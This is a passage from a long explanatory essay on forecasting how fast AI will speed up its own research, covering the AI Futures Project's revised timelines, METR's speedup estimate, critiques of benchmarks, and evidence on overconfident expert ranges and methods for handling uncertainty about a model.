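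The chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone is enough to make each doubling of AI's research speedup take less time than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

The test shows how much the forecast depends on one input, but it is weaker evidence about what that input should be. The 95% interval for the new rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure. Before December 2025, taste took 15.7 points to double, much slower than he assumed. Another measure in the same study, based on the quality of the final results regardless of computing power, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

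Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent rate continues, that it holds for research on a far larger scale than their single-chip experiments, and that skills they didn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve equally fast. None of the AI submissions they classified contained a truly new idea, so progress could slow if further gains require one. On the other hand, the AI runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs, and a larger budget might have raised the scores.

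They also applied their rate to Cunningham and colleagues' feedback loop. If AI directs all experiments and no money goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for returns to researcher quality. If human researchers still receive a third of research spending, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

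### The November 2026 update

The forecasts changed again after METR's assessment, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred an AI-caused speedup of 1.7x, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August the project had judged the world to be moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

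They used several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the AI Futures Model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
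| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only draws with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

A standard way to update a Monte Carlo model is to filter its draws, discarding those that don't match the new data and looking at what the rest predict. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November. Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 draws would therefore pass the filter, and those would have unusually fast feedback. If the real speedup had a cause that the model leaves out, those draws would be a poor guide to what happens next. Requiring them to also match a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 moved the date later, because the May figure showed slower growth than most of the remaining draws.

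Whether the earlier intervals contained the new dates depends on the forecaster. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so a date in 2027 is not far from his median. Lifland's 80% interval from December 2025 was for an automated coder, an easier milestone, and began in mid-2027, so a superhuman AI researcher in the first half of 2027 would have been outside it.

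Neither comparison is much of a test of accuracy, because no such AI researcher exists yet. A new forecast that falls inside an old interval shows only that the forecasters haven't contradicted themselves. Lifland's interval ran to 2085, so it would have contained almost any later revision.

The speedup is a better test because METR estimated it from data. It fell outside the central 90% interval of every forecaster's model. It also exceeded the 1.15x to 1.3x that, according to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Still, a calibrated forecaster should see a 4% event about once in 25 tries, and the forecasters' misses all come from the same observation. That observation is also uncertain, and at the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2x, within what Greenblatt expected.

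Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion. The adjustment for unknown mistakes didn't help either, because Lifland and Halstead had both used it to move their dates later. Their reasoning was sensible, but unknown mistakes can make a forecast too early or too late.

Some readers thought the update went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the same blogger, Zvi, agreed with its direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argued that people should have revised their views months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid progress.

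### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that workplace data contradict these forecasts. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own staff's tasks. At OpenAI, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. At Google, it succeeded at the same rate on tasks of about nine minutes. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, and the original *AI 2027* projection was more than 100 times longer.

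Part of this gap was expected. METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of about 3.3 to explain at OpenAI. Naam also acknowledges that the forecasters had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland set his threshold for a superhuman coder at 10 years partly to allow for this, while the other forecaster used 1.5 months, which is 80 times shorter.

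The effect of such an allowance depends on the curve. An extra factor of 80 delays the superhuman coder by 28 months if time horizons double every 4.5 months, but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve. A forecaster who uses the superexponential curve could therefore make a generous allowance for the gap and hardly change the date.

A constant gap would push back the forecast dates without changing the rate of progress. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, as it did at OpenAI between June and October. If it keeps widening, the forecasts are wrong about the rate as well as the level. But four months at one company is a short record, and difficult tasks may become more common as staff learn to delegate more.

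The objection also applies less to the November forecasts than to the 2025 ones. Time horizons are now only one of several factors in the forecasts, and the biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of that acceleration. METR had largely ruled out one of those inputs, training compute, as the cause.

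The AI Futures Project does not appear to have replied to him publicly. Workplace data from Anthropic would be the most useful evidence, because the 1.7x estimate comes from Anthropic, but it has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

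## How often stated ranges contain the true value

Most speedup estimates, like the AI Futures Project's dates, can't be checked against a known answer. Psychologists test how well people estimate ranges by asking them questions whose answers are known. If people were well calibrated, their 90% ranges would contain the true answer nine times in ten, but in most experiments they contain it closer to five times in ten.

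### Ranges in experiments

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa did the best-known early work in the 1960s and described it in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (online edition 2013). For each unknown quantity, they asked people for a lower number that the true value had a 25% chance of being below and a higher number that it had a 25% chance of being above. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991) calls this method direct fractile assessment. Half the true values should have fallen between the two numbers, but only about a third did. Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling people to widen their ranges would not be enough, because the size of the error varied so much between people and between questions.

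The errors are worse in the tails. In typical experiments, the truth falls outside people's 50% ranges 55% to 75% of the time instead of 50%, and outside their 98% ranges 20% to 45% of the time instead of 2%. If errors follow a bell curve, the 50% ranges would need to be 1.1 to 2.1 times as wide to contain the truth as often as they should, and the 98% ranges 1.8 to 3.1 times as wide. Widening a forecast just enough to correct its 50% range will therefore usually leave its 98% range too narrow.

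The table shows how the result changes with how the question is asked. The last column again assumes a bell curve. If the speedup is log-normal, the widening applies to its logarithm.

| What people gave | Stated coverage | Actual coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower quartiles | 50% | About 33% | 1.6x |
| A low and a high number | 90% | About 50% | 2.4x |
| Limits and a best guess, then their confidence in the limits | 80% | 68% | 1.3x |

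The second row is the mistake that widened the three-factor laboratory example to between 0.4x and 150x.

Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people for a number that the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding, and separately for one that it had a 90% chance of falling below. The two answers form an 80% range. People who gave a range this way were modestly less overconfident than people who were asked for an 80% range in a single question.

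The third row comes from a four-step method described in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*. Experts give a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then rate how confident they are that the limits contain the truth. They were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 20.3. In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran divided the range of possible values into bins and asked for the probability of each. This reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it.

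Some of the bias may come from what people mean by "90%". When researchers asked people to estimate how many of their ten 90% ranges contained the true value, the average answer was six. People who answer this way partly know that their ranges are too narrow, which may be why asking a different question helps.

Knowing the subject doesn't seem to make people's ranges much more likely to contain the true value. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego for ranges about the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on only one topic. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed the true value about as often.

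### Error bars in physics

Physicists have better data than people answering quiz questions, and they report uncertainty as part of their job. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values with later, more precise ones. The reported uncertainties were still consistently too small, and newer results often fell outside older error bars.

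Henrion and Fischhoff measured this with a "surprise index", the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. For accurate, bell-shaped error bars, the index would be about 2%, the rate at which the true value should fall outside a 98% range.

In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his error was four times his stated uncertainty.

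Physicists can use the scatter of repeated readings to estimate random errors, but not errors from a fault in the apparatus or theory that shifts every reading the same way. They have to judge how large those errors might be, and Henrion and Fischhoff found that these judgements resemble the overconfident ones people make in psychology experiments. Laboratories that use the same method can share the same fault, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

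After many announced results failed to hold up, particle physicists eventually adopted a rule that a discovery needs a result at least five standard deviations from what they would expect without a new effect. If the error bars are accurate, chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a million tries, so the rule leaves a lot of room for error bars that are wrong.

### Testing experts before using them

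The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that scores experts on questions from their own field before relying on their other answers. Each expert gives a median and a 90% range for every question. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

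Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They tested whether each expert's answers were consistent with perfect calibration. About three quarters of the experts failed at the 5% level, whereas only one in 20 perfectly calibrated experts should fail.

That failure rate can't be converted directly into a hit rate, because an expert can fail by giving ranges that are too narrow or by consistently guessing too high or too low. An exercise on reliability for the Australian Department of Defence measured hit rates. The average expert's 90% ranges contained the truth 36% of the time, and would have needed to be about 3.5 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. Combining the experts' answers, and letting them discuss the questions and revise, improved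 calibration.

Some experts are better than others at stating ranges that contain the true value, and luck doesn't explain the difference. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Chance alone would be expected to produce two or three such studies.

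Cooke's method therefore gives more weight to experts who do well on the test questions. The usual alternative, averaging the experts' medians, typically produced errors 1.65 times as large. Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 is a reduction of 39%. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result achieves most of that reduction, cutting the error by 32%. In the ground-beef question, this median was close to 200, while the average of the experts' medians was 533.

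Weighting also does less for calibration than for precision. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights scored higher than equal weights in all but one of 33 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, and in 42 of 49 when the test questions were held back from the weighting. The score increases with both accuracy and narrowness. The performance-weighted combinations scored higher because their ranges were narrower, although equal weights gave slightly better calibration.

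The way experts' ranges are combined also affects how often the result contains the true value. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either range and overlaps neither. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and rather severe mistake. Tadepalli's combination of four estimates of efficiency growth had a similar effect.

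### The record on AI

Forecasts about AI have a shorter record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

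| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
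| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters on both benchmarks and still guessed far too low. Three of his five intervals contained the true value, and in the other two cases he predicted much slower progress than occurred. This is weak evidence about his calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five independent questions about 8% of the time with 90% intervals and 26% of the time with 80% intervals.

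Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes forecasters look too cautious. If someone predicts a score of 32% by the end of 2026, a score of 94% in September shows that the forecast was too low, but a score of 25% in September doesn't yet show that it was too high. Todd's median of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may be one such overestimate. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, also judged her forecasts early. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, ten months before they were due. Early scoring can't explain the whole pattern, since two of the outcomes in the table were already too high by the end of 2025.

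AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The median for individual predictions was 84%.

### Forecasts of the speedup itself

METR's central figures imply a 1.7x speedup for Anthropic, well above the 1.15x to 1.3x that Greenblatt had expected for 2026. The implied speedup is at most 1.5 times his forecast, but the gain over 1x is 0.7, which is two to five times the 0.15 to 0.3 he expected.

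METR's estimate is too uncertain to show how large the miss was. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration in benchmark scores ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the choice of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution was about 1.3x, at the top of Greenblatt's range. METR suggested that the gap between 1.4x and Anthropic's 1.9x may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

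Greenblatt's other forecasts were also cautious. Writing for Redwood Research, he expected AI to make research engineering at leading companies about 2x faster by early 2027. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic's researchers was already about 2.5x in the second quarter of 2026, though it measures a slightly different quantity. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

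METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. It asked them whether "effective compute" would grow as much in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

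The gap nearly closed, with medians of 20.5% and 18%, when METR asked them to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. This suggests that the superforecasters had mainly doubted that AI would become so capable, and were less sceptical about what would follow if it did.

Nobody can score this forecast yet, but its threshold may be closer than the 8% suggests. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities began rising about 1.9 times as fast in April 2024, and METR's 1.4x for all developers compares the past year with a period that began at about that time. Multiplying the two gives a pace about 2.7 times the one before April 2024. Using Anthropic's 1.9x instead of METR's 1.4x gives 3.6 times. These comparisons are rough because index points are not the same as effective compute, and the faster pace would have to last two years. The survey was also tiny, and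 on several questions its participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

### When every factor is too low

Consistently guessing low causes a larger error in a product than in a single estimate. If a forecaster multiplies three factors and each estimate is 30% too low, the forecast is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34 times the true speedup, or 66% too low.

Independent errors of the same size would partly cancel. The table compares the two cases. In the last column, each factor has a random error with a log standard deviation of ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36.

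| Number of factors | Total if every factor is 30% too low | Truth ÷ forecast | Typical error if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% too low | 1.4x | 1.4x either way |
| 3 | 66% too low | 2.9x | 1.9x either way |
| 5 | 83% too low | 5.9x | 2.2x either way |
| 7 | 92% too low | 12.1x | 2.6x either way |

On a log scale, an error shared by all the factors grows in proportion to the number of factors. The Monte Carlo interval widens only with the square root of that number if the model draws the factors independently, so with enough factors the shared error exceeds the interval's width.

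If each of the laboratory's three median estimates of 2x is 30% too low, the true value of each factor is 2.86x, well within its range of 1x to 4x. The true total is then 23x, at about the 93rd percentile of the draws. With a fourth factor of the same kind, the true total would fall outside the model's 90% interval even though every factor was inside its own range, so checking the factors one at a time would not reveal the problem.

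The shared error can also be upward. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial overstated their own speedup by a factor of about 1.5, while forecasters of AI progress have mostly guessed too low. A model that combines self-reported gains with forecasts of future progress may therefore contain errors in both directions, which would offset each other only by chance.

### Many misses or one?

Benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical results all depend on how fast AI improves, so anyone who underestimated that would probably have missed several of the six forecasts that failed in Todd's table. Todd explains many of his own errors this way. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so his forecasts on several questions were too low. He also made a separate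 mistake by treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when on the usual curve it is closer to one from 10% to 20%.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, they give as much information about the average bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 forecasts are worth only 1.9 independent ones, and no number of forecasts could be worth more than two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts. The psychology experiments don't have this problem to the same degree, because one quiz question has little to do with the next, and Cooke's 49 studies cover fields from volcanoes to food poisoning.

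The evidence that people's ranges are too narrow is much stronger than the evidence that AI forecasts are too slow. The AI Futures Project's scenario was too fast for 2025, but by November 2026 its August model had turned out to be too slow in forecasting the speedup from AI. Correcting the model for the first error would have made the second one worse.

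## What the cases share, and how to allow for a wrong model

The seven estimates use quite different formulas, but each result is right only if its formula and inputs are.

| Case | Formula and inputs | Source of the ranges | Dependence | Published result | Largest known omission or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor core melts (1975) | Sum of accident sequences, each a product of many failure rates | Mostly other industries' records | In the trees where known, otherwise a compromise between extremes | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 a year | Unidentified common causes |
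| Civilisations in the galaxy (2018) | Product of 7 factors | Judgement | Independent draws | 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Very wide range for the origin of life |
| Kwa's estimate from lines of code | Code output raised to two powers, 3 inputs | One company figure, two informed guesses | Not modelled | No interval (sampling the inputs gives 1.2x to 1.9x) | Code that adds little value |
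| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Ratio of 2 fitted slopes | Benchmark scores | Not a product of separate factors | 1.5x to 2.8x (95%) | Index may overstate gains on other tasks |
| Davidson and Houlden | Feedback loop, 4 inputs | Judgement, with some measurements | Independent draws | 18% chance of ten years' progress in one | Wider doubt about the limits of software |
| Tadepalli | Smaller of 2 ratios, 6 inputs | Mostly published growth rates | Independent draws, shared denominator | 0.44 to 2.21 (95%), both returns above 1 in 49% of draws | Computing power for experiments |
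| AI Futures Project (April 2025) | Years of human work divided by a rising speedup, 3 gaps | Judgement | Speedups held fixed | Superintelligence between June 2027 and after 2100 (80%) | Uncertainty about the speedups |

### Which intervals rest on data

Only METR's interval is a statistical confidence interval, calculated from the scatter of benchmark scores. Tadepalli's inputs and the reactor team's failure rates also come mostly from data, but combining or applying that data took judgement. The galaxy model, Forethought's simulation and the AI Futures Project's forecast rest mainly on judgement.

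Having data didn't prevent large omissions. In all seven cases, the main weakness is in the formula, the measure or the choice of ranges, so more Monte Carlo draws would not reveal it.

Most of the forecasters knew this. METR's staff and the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave their own separate ranges, and Davidson and Houlden call their model "extremely basic" and put little faith in its specific numbers. A verbal warning doesn't help a reader who needs a range, but several methods turn such doubts into numbers.

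### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility of a flaw. For the same reason, a risk can be real even when its calculated probability is zero. Forethought's simulation, for example, gives zero probability to more than 16 years' worth of progress.

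To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model built from that theory and the calculations. The chance that all three are adequate is

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations).

They give examples of each kind of failure, two of which involved published ranges:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat, and the true age is more than 100 times his upper figure.
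- **Model:** American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Speedup estimates are usually short programs or spreadsheets, where calculation errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, and audits that found error rates of around 88% in working spreadsheets. Many errors are harmless, but some change the answer. In 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted time horizons, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Figures for older models changed less, so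 the mistake had also made growth look slightly too fast.

The hypothetical laboratory's three factors gave a median speedup of 8x and a 90% interval of 2.4x to 26.6x. A forecaster might be 95% sure of the theory, 75% sure that the three factors multiply and 98% sure of the arithmetic. The product is 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that something is seriously wrong.

The model gives about a 0.2% chance of a total speedup above 64x. If the chance is 2% when the argument is flawed, the overall figure is 0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 0.7%, more than three times as high. The chance of at least a 4x speedup changes much less proportionally, falling from 83% to 73% if the forecaster assumes even odds when the argument is flawed.

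Nearly all of the 0.7% depends on the guess of 2%, and P(X | not A) is usually the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra doubt could just as easily lower a probability as raise it. They reply that when a calculated probability is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. That reply works for a probability of one in a billion, but a forecaster of speedups may have a particular flaw in mind, such as a bottleneck that would make 64x impossible. Allowing for that flaw would lower the chance to about 0.15%.

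A second argument can reduce the problem if it would fail for different reasons. Physicists assessing whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a dangerous black hole used three separate arguments, with each later one covering the case where the earlier ones failed. Estimates of AI's speedup rarely rest on arguments that independent. The AI Futures Project's three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave similar answers, but they all fed into the same model.

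### Averaging over rival models

A forecaster who can describe what might be wrong with a model can build an alternative and give each model a weight. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) recommends combining the models' whole distributions in a weighted mixture. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) proposes the same approach for models of medical treatments and notes that analysts in that field rarely account formally for uncertainty about a model's structure.

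The alternative for the laboratory is a bottleneck model, in which one slow step limits everything else. Its 90% range is 1.3x to 3x, with a median of about 2x. The next table shows the effect of giving this model different weights.

| Weight on the bottleneck model | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0x | 2.4x to 26.6x |
| 10% | 7.2x | 1.8x to 26x |
| 30% | 5.3x | 1.5x to 23x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 1.4x to 20x |

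With a 30% weight, both ends of the interval move down and the median falls by a third, so doubt about a model can shift an interval as well as widen it. The median is much more sensitive to the weight than the interval is. Raising the weight from 30% to 50% barely changes the interval but lowers the median from 5x to 3x.

On a log scale, with a 30% weight on the bottleneck model, the variance within the two models averages 0.39 and the variance between them is 0.41. About half the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing which model is right, and a forecaster who used only the original model would leave that half out.

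Evidence about the weights is hard to get. METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones. But according to thezvi, METR also said that its understanding of them had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't use it to set their own weights.

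### Ten models of the oil price

Averaging works well only if at least one of the models is roughly right. Draper's main example is a 1980 forecasting exercise by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum. Its 43 economists and energy experts ran ten leading oil price models on the same 12 scenarios, so differences between forecasts for the same scenario came from the models.

In the central scenario, the average forecast for 1986 was $39 a barrel, and the spread between the models implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By then, governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

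Draper calculated what the group could have forecast in 1980 with the information it already had. He gave the central scenario a weight of 32%, divided the rest among the other 11, and assumed that each individual forecast could be off by about 25%. The 90% range widened to between $20 and $92, which still did not include the actual value. Differences between scenarios and differences between models each contributed about 40% of the variance, and errors in individual forecasts contributed the other 20%.

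He argues that the wider range would have encouraged much more hedging, and that a price of $13 was unlikely but "by no means out of the question". This is generous, because the first percentile of his distribution was about $14. Most of the added width was also in the wrong direction. The top of the range rose by $41 and the bottom fell by only $7, because the most unusual scenarios involved a sudden drop in OPEC's production capacity. The lowest average forecast in any scenario was $29, more than twice the actual price.

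The exercise also shows that agreement between models in ordinary conditions can be misleading. In the central scenario, the models' forecasts had a standard deviation of $8, about a fifth of the average. When OPEC's capacity fell sharply, it was $44, more than half the average. Models of AI progress may diverge in the same way, because their builders fit them to similar recent data and then use them to forecast a period in which AI does the research itself. For example, titotal's two curves matched METR's past time horizons almost equally well but disagreed completely about 2030.

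Averaging over models gives no weight to a model that nobody included. Draper advises looking for plausible alternatives that make very different predictions, since adding ten variants of the same formula achieves little. He also warns against expecting data to choose between all possible models, because even for ten yes-or-no observations, describing every possible model takes more than 1,000 numbers.

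Tadepalli lists five central estimates of r, the returns to AI research, from separate teams: 0.83, 1.07, 1.2, 1.26 and 1.89. Four are above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because two of them are based on computer vision, and a mistake in the usual way of estimating r would affect several at once. The spread shows how much the teams' data and choices matter, but it doesn't measure how wrong their shared assumptions might be.

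### Adding a model-error term

If all the candidates may be wrong, a forecaster can add an error term instead of another model. Oakley (2009), in *An Overview of Structural Model Uncertainty*, lists "model discrepancy", the difference between a model's output and reality, alongside model averaging as a way of handling structural uncertainty. For a speedup, the natural scale is logarithmic:

ln(true speedup) = ln(model's speedup) + error.

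If the error is independent of the model's inputs, its variance on the log scale adds to theirs. The laboratory's total has a log standard deviation of 0.73. Adding an error with a log standard deviation of 0.7, about a factor of two in either direction, raises this to √(0.73² + 0.7²) = 1.01. The median stays at 8x and the 90% interval widens to about 1.5x to 42x.

| Log standard deviation of the error | Comparable in size to | 90% interval | Chance of more than 64x |
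|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No error | 2.4x to 26.6x | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | Extra width in METR's staff range | 2.3x to 28x | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | Spread of the five estimates of r | 2.2x to 29x | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | A factor of two | 1.5x to 42x | 2% |
| 1.1 | The miss in the oil forecast, a factor of three | 0.9x to 70x | 6% |

An error much smaller than the existing spread hardly changes the interval, because the squares of the two add. Forecasters whose inputs are already very uncertain can therefore ignore small modelling errors, but the same errors matter much more when the inputs are narrow. Kwa's research speedup has a log standard deviation of about 0.13, so even an error of 0.2 would widen its interval from 1.2x to 1.9x to about 1.0x to 2.2x.

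The 0.2 in the table comes from comparing METR's two ranges. If the staff put 90% probability on their range of 1.3x to 3x, its log standard deviation is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the index. The square root of the difference between their squares is about 0.2, which represents the uncertainty from everything the index omits.

Adding an error term of 0.7 to the ten oil models would have given a 90% range of roughly $12 to $130, which just includes the actual price. This is partly hindsight, and such a wide range would have told planners little except to hedge. But the error term allows for a price lower than any model predicted, which averaging the models could not do to the same extent.

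The main limitation of an error term is that it normally widens the range equally in both directions on a log scale. If most of a forecaster's doubts are about bottlenecks, this adds probability above 26.6x for no good reason, and averaging with a bottleneck model is better. An error term suits mistakes whose direction the forecaster can't guess, such as the unknown ones that Lifland and Halstead allowed for by moving their dates later.

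### Bounds without independence

All the intervals so far assume that the laboratory's three factors are independent. A forecaster who doesn't want to assume anything about dependence can instead calculate how far the total could go in the worst case. For the upper end, the forecaster divides the 5% above the interval equally among the factors.

Each factor has a median of 2x and a log standard deviation of 0.421, so its chance of exceeding 4.9x is one in 60. The chance that at least one of the three exceeds 4.9x is therefore at most three in 60, or 5%, however the factors depend on each other. If none exceeds it, the total speedup is at most 4.9³, or about 118x. The same calculation for low values gives a lower limit of about 0.5x. The range from 0.5x to 118x therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing the true total, provided the formula and the three separate ranges are right.

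This simple method gives a slightly wider interval than necessary. The tightest limits that hold for every kind of dependence are 0.6x and about 106x. That interval is still wider than the 1x to 64x from perfect correlation, which many forecasters would assume is the worst case. Perfect correlation makes the highest values of all the factors coincide, so a few draws are enormous. The 95th percentile is highest when the highest values of one factor coincide with moderately high values of the others, which spreads the large totals over the whole top 5%.

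Such extreme patterns are unlikely in practice, so 0.5x to 118x is a poor forecast. The bounds are more useful for checking whether dependence matters. Dependence has little effect on Tadepalli's headline share. For the laboratory, it could make the top of the interval four times higher than under independence, so it is worth asking how the factors are linked.

### When a model's interval is too wide

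Judging by these cases, and by the evidence that people's 90% ranges often miss the true value, intervals that assume the model is right are usually too narrow. But estimates that attract this much scrutiny are not a random sample, and an interval can also be too wide.

One reason is that a cautious forecaster may give ranges that are too wide, so that what is treated as a 90% range is really a 99% range. If the laboratory's "1x to 4x" had a 99% chance of holding each factor, the correct 90% interval for the total would be 3.7x to 17x, not 2.4x to 26.6x. The galaxy model's range of 50 orders of magnitude for the rate at which life starts may be an extreme case.

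Ignoring negative correlation also makes the interval too wide. In the laboratory case, a correlation of −0.25 between each pair of factors was enough to narrow it to 3.4x–18.7x.

Evidence from outside the model can narrow the range much more. Suppose a separate measurement of the laboratory's output gives a speedup of 4x, with a 90% range of 2x to 8x. If its errors are independent of the model's, the forecaster should average the two estimates on a log scale, weighting each by one over its variance. This gives the measurement three quarters of the weight. The combined median is 4.8x, with a 90% interval of 2.6x to 8.7x, which excludes most of the upper half of the original range.

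Allowing for more possible models can even reduce uncertainty. The statistician Ronald Fisher analysed Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights and assumed that the errors followed a bell curve. George Box and George Tiao later allowed for other symmetric shapes. Draper notes that their approach can give a more certain estimate of the average height difference, although it starts with more doubt about the model. A wider set of models can include one that fits the data better, and that model may give a tighter estimate. Forecasters of AI speedups can seldom rely on this, because they have too little data to favour any model strongly.

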